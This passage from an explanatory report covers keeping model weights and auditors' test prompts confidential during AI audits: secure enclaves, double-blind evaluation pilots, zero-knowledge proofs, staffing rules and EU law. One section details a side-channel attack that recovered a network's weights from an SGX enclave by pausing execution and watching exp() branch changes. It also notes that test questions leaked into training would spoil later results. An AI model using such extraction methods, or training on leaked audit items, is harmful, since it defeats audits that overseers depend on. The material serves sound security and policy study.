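The developer could also read the auditor's test questions in detailed logs. It might then train on them, even by accident, and make later results meaningless. Brundage and colleagues argue that secure test environments should prevent the company under audit from observing or influencing the tests. A developer can't fully inspect an auditor's queries without seeing the questions, which is one reason for interest in secure enclaves.

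### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read it. The processor also produces a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built in. Both parties can check this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, before they send the model or the test questions.

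Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that a secure enclave protects the data unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, or the software in the enclave has a flaw. The enclave doesn't restrict what approved code may return, so a developer would still need to limit the results. For example, if both parties approve a program that outputs every activation, the auditor will receive every activation.

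Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, points out that attestation can show that the right model processed the right input, but not that the evaluation was fair or correct. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using attestation to publish signed benchmark results, so that users can check whether they are talking to the model that passed, and describes a prototype that used Llama 3.1.

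OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot with GPT-2 protected no real secrets. Researchers in that pilot could see the model's whole architecture. The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts. The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

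Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their setup. Each side was supposed to be able to check that the other's hidden code called only approved functions, none of which could send data out. But Google's code for running Gemini relied on proprietary components that the team judged too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The largest models need many connected machines, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

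This pilot did more to protect the evaluators' questions than Google's trade secrets. The model ran in Google's own cloud, and an ordinary API would have hidden its weights from the evaluators too. The published tests used only prompts and replies, so they don't show whether an enclave could support an audit of activations. The slowdown seems small. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent and say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

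Enclaves can leak through side channels, such as the pattern in which a program uses memory. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from a small neural network running in an enclave built with SGX, an older Intel technology. They had full control of the operating system, as a dishonest cloud provider would, and could pause the enclave after every instruction to see which areas of memory it had used.

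The network's activation function used software that calculates e^x and runs different code when x is very large or very small. The researchers changed one input until the software switched code. At that point they knew the weighted sum entering the neuron, which gave them one linear equation. Twelve such equations were enough to find a neuron's 11 weights and its bias.

They recovered all 1,200 parameters of the first layer this way. With about 20 queries per parameter, the average error was below 0.01, but the worst was 4.5. With 55 queries, the worst error was about 0.15. They could only partly recover deeper layers.

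The attack was demonstrated in a very different setting from a language model running on a graphics chip. The researchers could send the network numbers of any size, whereas a language model takes tokens. Spielman and colleagues also note that normalising or rounding the inputs would probably limit the attack to partial recovery, and that some optimised mathematical software avoids the code paths that reveal information. But other researchers have paused and monitored programs in a similar way on Intel's newer TDX technology, which the Gemini pilot used for its main memory.

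Where the enclave runs determines who could use a side channel. An auditor who only sends code to the developer's data centre doesn't control the operating system there. If the developer sent its model to an enclave in the auditor's data centre, the auditor's administrators would have that control, as Spielman's group did. A developer worried about its weights should therefore prefer to host the enclave itself, and one worried about appearing to tamper with tests should prefer that a third party host it.

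### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can run a test itself and use a cryptographic proof to convince an auditor that a particular model produced the answers. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof with each answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

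A proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing it takes far more computation than producing the answer. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that this overhead was still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. That judgement already looks dated, because *Sable* (2026) describes proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model and compares their overhead with that of other systems.

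| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA 2 13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.56, counting only active parameters | Yes |

If these rates held for Llama 3 70B, proving a million tokens on one graphics chip would take about 25 days with zkLLM and 11 hours with FlashProve. This comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things. FlashProve's rate also comes from fairly short texts of 1,024 tokens, and it would be slower on longer ones. An 11-hour proof might be acceptable for a benchmark that decides whether a company can release a model, but it would be poorly suited to exploratory work.

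Some faster proofs leak the information a developer wants to protect. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time to prove a Llama 2 7B result from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by letting the verifier check only selected paths through the network. But each proof contains the activations and weights on those paths, so a developer that answered enough of these checks would gradually reveal its model.

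A proof also covers only the calculation the developer ran. An auditor would still have to choose the tests and make sure customers receive the same model.

### Staff, contracts and liability

Technical safeguards do little to stop an evaluator from remembering what an engineer said. Developers can make evaluators work on site, on monitored company devices, and can limit sensitive documents to a supervised reading room. These controls make it hard to carry away terabytes of activations, but they don't help when the architecture can be described in a few lines. They also make audits slower and more expensive for evaluators in other countries.

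Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, because they have to inspect a competitor's secrets before they know whether the deal will go ahead. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing their solution, a "clean team" whose members can see the confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. In an AI audit, someone who had studied one developer's training methods might stay off audits of its competitors for a year.

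An audit firm can also divide the work so that no one person learns the whole training recipe. The auditors may then miss problems that only someone who sees several parts of the system together would notice.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they assess and require a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. They recognise that strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people, so they suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

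Developers can have evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement covering what they remember, and can ban them from calculating the model's weights. The agreement should define the secrets narrowly, because a clause covering everything an evaluator learned would also let the developer suppress bad results. One workable arrangement is to give the board the full report and publish a redacted version.

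Liability is more useful for deterring leaks than for compensating developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit with some internal access would cost $1 million or more. If a small non-profit charged $1 million and leaked a model that cost $78 million to train, it could not repay even the training cost. Professional sanctions may worry evaluators more than liability does, since losing their accreditation would end their business.

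### What European law requires

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the authorities that enforce the act, and others involved in applying it, to keep the information they obtain confidential and to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. It is less clear how far this duty covers an evaluator that a developer hires voluntarily, so the developer would be unwise to rely on it instead of a contract.

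The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify which internals that includes. Charnock and colleagues write that appropriate access can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they propose a level of access for each.

| Standard in the code | Access proposed by Charnock and colleagues | When it might suit |
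|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | Large improvements in ability |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or when privacy tools can protect the model |

This is a proposal from January 2026, not an official interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change. Under it, a developer could test a minor update using only text replies. Brundage and colleagues ask for more access. Even the lowest level on their scale, a basic audit lasting a few weeks, includes logits. That access would be enough for the attack on a model's final layer, unless the developer released only results.
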